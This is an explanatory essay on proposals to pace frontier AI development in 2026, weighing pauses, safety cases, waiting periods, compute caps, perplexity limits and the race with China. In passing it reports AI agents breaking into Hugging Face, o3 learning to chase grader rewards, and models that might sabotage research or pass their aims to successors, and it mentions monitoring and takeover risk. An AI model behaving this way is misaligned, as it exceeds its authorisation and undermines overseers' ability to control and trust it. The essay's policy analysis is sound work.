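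Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for alignment researchers to make good use of the extra time. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He now believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

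He seems right that alignment researchers would have learned little about agents from a pause in 2023. But the letter also asked for safety protocols and outside audits, and people could have worked on those without dangerous models to study. Three years later, companies were still working out how to give outside evaluators access.

A better argument against an early pause is overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a restriction and allows a sudden jump once it ends. Suppose every company stops improving its models for 12 months while chips and ideas accumulate, then advances at twice the usual speed until it is back on its old path. A capability that was six months away arrives in month 15, nine months late. One that was 18 months away arrives in month 21, three months late, and one that was two years away arrives on time. On the same assumptions, a six-month pause starting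 in March 2023 would have stopped delaying anything by March 2024, though people would have kept whatever they learned during the pause.

Gan's result that an early pause beats a late one is consistent with this. His calculations begin when AI fully automates software engineering, well after 2023, so "early" means early in the dangerous period. A pause long before that period wastes much of the delay, and a pause near its end comes after most of the danger has passed.

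People who plan to slow down at the last safe moment could also miss it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may go over it if the brakes work more slowly than expected. If a government needs six months to pass and enforce a limit, and its forecast of the danger could be wrong by three months, it has to start nine months before the forecast date.

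Westover adds that a company that slows down now makes a sacrifice its rivals can see, while they have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. Governments may also find it harder to act if they wait. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which world events and changes in AI development could leave them unable to restrain it. Carlsmith proposes to "build the brakes" early, so that people can slow down if the evidence gets worse. He would apply restraint at each new level of capability instead of relying on one long pause.

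### Safety cases as gates

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Under one popular proposal, a company must convince outside auditors with a safety case before it deploys a model. If the auditors find the argument weak, the company must halt development until it has answered their objections. This rule delays only systems that nobody can show to be safe, and it rewards companies for doing safety research. Carlsmith thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those already required for nuclear power and commercial flight.

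Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while the company and its investors pressed for approval. They might then officially approve systems that are no safer than before, or favor some companies over others. A rule about deployment also wouldn't stop thieves from copying a model or its recipe. It could also discourage companies from running tests in which an agent might misbehave, since they would lose approval if it did.

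In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nonetheless regard a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, as the best long-run arrangement. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1% per month for each company. Three companies at 1% would together create a 30% risk over a year, so a sensible limit would have to be far lower. But nobody has a method for distinguishing a monthly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. For now, safety cases are useful for stopping models with obvious faults, but too weak to determine the pace of development on their own.

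### Waiting periods, postponed training and compute caps

Other measures slow development without requiring anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, such as a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included this "speed limit" among five principles for a law, along with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and pacing in general. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, which an agency could lengthen.

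Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Larsen and Dean would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. The AI Futures Project, which published their plan, has estimated how much time each of these measures would gain. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do most AI research.

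| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
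| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

The figures for waiting periods and postponed training are medians of very wide ranges, taken from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The year for the compute cap is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean, who assume the cap starts in January 2027. The rows are not strictly comparable because they measure delays to different events. All the estimates come from a group that campaigns for slower progress, so estimates from other sources would help.

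The differences between the measures make sense, though. Postponing a training run achieves so little because researchers keep improving their methods and data during the six weeks, so the run starts later but produces a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. Anthropic mainly wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

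A waiting period does more because it slows the researchers. If they must wait 75 days to use each new model, their AI assistant is always 75 days behind the best one built. This lag has little effect when models improve slowly, but a large effect when each model speeds up work on the next. That may be why the later milestone in the table is delayed more than the earlier one. The wait also gives people time to examine a model before it can sabotage research or pass its aims on to its successor.

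Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significant improvements, so a company could try to split one large advance into several that each seem minor. Westover would lengthen the wait to six months, and Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine.

A compute cap slows all capability research, whether people or AI systems do it. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. It raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, and the share for research with little effect on capabilities from 4% to 11%. Customers would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones, whereas in Gan's cheapest policy the safety researchers' compute comes out of the customers' share.

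The main practical difficulty is deciding what counts as capability research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes erring on the strict side and ignoring work that needs little compute. Lifland and colleagues propose a cleverer solution, in which a company would have to devote at least, say, 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not need to decide what was safety research, because a company that hid capability work there would be giving it to its competitors. However, if a company hid capability work there anyway, everyone would get the capability.

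A compute cap can't stop people from having ideas, and testing a good idea may take few chips. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover by AI. They want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

### Limits on capability itself

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people must keep control of their future but should continue to build smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and people's own abilities grow.

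Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a way to measure capability for this purpose. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that gives the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10% has a loss of 1.07 and a perplexity of 2.9, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know which capabilities. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" based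 on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. This is very close to Bostrom's original idea, since developers would delay the dangerous capability until they had a particular protective technology.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of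 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

A limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. That could make alignment harder, because this training can teach a model to aim for what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues found with o3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Ivanov used perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on a combined capability index. At the same perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, while the best open models' scores rose 13.3. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same pattern holds for the leading companies. If it does, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of their progress.

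Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model which never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Even honest companies' results are hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 150, one that splits it into 130 tokens has a loss of 1.15 per token, and one that splits it into 200 tokens has a loss of 0.75 per token. A third party could correct for this by testing every model on the same texts and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

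Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do good as it stands. Their biggest worry is overhang, since companies would keep discovering better training methods they could not yet use. Somebody could steal those methods, or a company could abandon the limit and jump ahead. They concede that nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem. A compute cap leaves a company with chips it can switch back to capability research, and a waiting period leaves it with strong models it has not yet used. Overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents. Governments can reduce overhang by lifting a limit gradually.

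### Whether a year or two would be enough

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Amodei is the best-known advocate of pacing. His plan starts with giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement that includes China.

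Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a pause would deprive people of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He believes the danger isn't fixed and that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals for a law and disagrees with him mainly about time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research.

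Amodei's own forecasts partly support Lifland. A two-year delay starting in 2027 would end before 2030, the earliest date by which Amodei expected a reliable "brain scan" for AI models. Other safeguards may be ready sooner, and AI may speed up interpretability research, but a plan to delay by only a year or two depends on one of these happening.

A pause of many years would be very hard to sustain. Carlsmith doubts that governments could maintain one for decades, because too many groups could build AI, a new leader could withdraw, and nobody can reliably monitor research on algorithms. If 2% of the world's AI chips escaped an agreement and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years those chips, running the latest algorithms, could do the same amount of work as 54% of the world's chips could at the start.

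The two plans differ more over the years after 2027 than over 2027 itself. Both begin with limits inside the United States, and a compute cap that provided an extra year would help either plan. During that year, safety researchers might show whether they were making the progress Amodei hopes for, and diplomats could find out whether China was willing to sign an agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies would also have to use the time to introduce serious preventive controls, which he thought they still lacked.

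### The case against any slowdown

The strongest argument for going ahead at full speed is that people are dying of things that better AI might cure. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. In 2026, Bostrom analysed the best timing for superintelligence, considering only the interests of people now alive. In Carlsmith's summary, Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, so each year of delay adds a real risk that they die before it arrives. He concludes that delays of more than a few years generally make these people worse off, even with perfect coordination.

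Perhaps surprisingly, the conclusion holds even if superintelligence would at first be 99% likely to kill everyone. What matters most is how quickly research reduces that risk. A simple model shows why. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every $h$ years while people wait, and each year of waiting carries a background risk $m$ that safe superintelligence would remove. The chance of a good outcome after waiting $t$ years is

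$$e^{-mt}\left(1 - 0.2\times 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

For people now alive, $m$ is the 0.75% yearly chance of death. For humanity's survival, Carlsmith suggests a yearly risk of about 0.1% from catastrophes other than AI. The delays that maximise the chance of a good outcome are:

| Research halves the risk every | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 7 years |
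| 5 years | 10 years | 24 years |
| 20 years | 3 years | 57 years |
| 50 years | none | 79 years |

If the risk starts at 99% instead of 20%, the first figure rises only from about four years to six and a half. For people now alive, a long delay is best only when safety research makes moderate progress. Fast research soon leaves them little to gain from waiting longer, and very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

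The longest delays in the table are unrealistic because they depend on the assumptions that research never runs out of easy discoveries and that the world gets no more dangerous in the meantime, though engineered pathogens may well become easier to make. The model also understates the loss from waiting because it leaves out how much better life might become. But it overstates that loss by assuming that superintelligence would prevent every death at once. If superintelligence prevented a third of deaths, a year's delay would reduce survival among people now alive by about 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.75.

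Carlsmith thinks a few years of delay, and possibly many more, would be worthwhile in a well-coordinated world. A year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Reductions of that size seem easy to achieve at first if the risk is 20%, but they can't continue for long if it is only 1%, so people who think the danger is that small have a consistent reason to oppose more than a short slowdown. He criticises advocates of restraint who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a limit, because other dangers continue during the delay.

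He is harsher about people who accept that some realistic futures require a slowdown but refuse to prepare for one. He writes that their position for those futures amounts to "our plan is to die".

A slowdown need not take away the AI that people already have. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, doctors and scientists could use existing models more than before, including to reduce other dangers during the delay. People would miss only the benefits that require stronger systems. That loss may still be very large, but it is smaller than the deaths in Bostrom's argument suggest, at least for a delay of a year.

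### Rivals and China

Opponents of a slowdown also argue that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. They often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate too.

In his example, extinction is 50% likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if its rival does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. The values are 1 for a world led by your country, 0.5 for one led by the rival, 0.75 for a mixture and 0 for extinction. If the rival is racing, building it first is worth 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth 0.2, so your country should race. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Racing would be better in both cases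 only if a world led by the rival were worth less than about 0.11, which is almost as bad as extinction.

Each side's expectations can therefore determine the outcome. A government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat makes both sides more likely to race. But the example applies only if both governments believe the danger is real, and Carlsmith accepts that a leader who does not believe this will race regardless.

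The US may be able to slow down somewhat even without an agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, since a research lead of a few months could vanish if somebody stole the models. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

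These figures suggest how strict a cap could be. Cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 15% leaves it with 23% of the original amount. Because the American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of the Chinese one, it would still have 0.82 times as much for capability research as a Chinese laboratory that kept devoting 64% to it. By the same relationship between compute and speed, its research would be about 10% slower than the Chinese laboratory's. It would lose its lead gradually, and probably more slowly than the 10% difference implies, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have weaker ones to learn from. Lifland and colleagues count this as a benefit of slowing down at home, and Gan's follower needed a year to close a six-month gap for the same reason.

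A year under the cap therefore looks acceptable, although Parrack's case would weaken if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute while American companies could not. Slowing down for many years looks too risky without an agreement with China. If negotiations fail, Lifland's fallback includes slowing China down by means that Westover describes as sabotage. Such measures could provoke the kind of great-power conflict that is itself an existential risk. The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk, and Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

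Pacing might slow a company less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier company might avoid some of these setbacks, though nobody has shown that it would avoid enough of them to make up a year of lost time.

### Who sets the pace

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers with worse products and higher prices. A private agreement among AI companies to hold back better models could look much the same, whatever its purpose. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal.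 Each company could also adopt a published limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. But any of them could drop the limit when a rival pulled ahead.

Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead, even if its leaders sincerely fear the technology.

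This suspicion is better founded for some rules than for others. A cap on the share of compute that companies can use for research preserves their ranking, because a company with ten times as much compute as its rival can still use ten times as much for research. Safety cases and audits may also favour large companies, since small ones can less easily afford the specialists. But a limit on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so a leading company that accepts one gives up a valuable lead.

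International limits raise a larger problem of the same kind, because somebody has to decide when development may continue. Carlsmith worries that whoever decides could gain great power over the technology. Several governments could share the decision, but they would probably have to see one another's algorithms to judge whether a system was safe, and few would agree to that.
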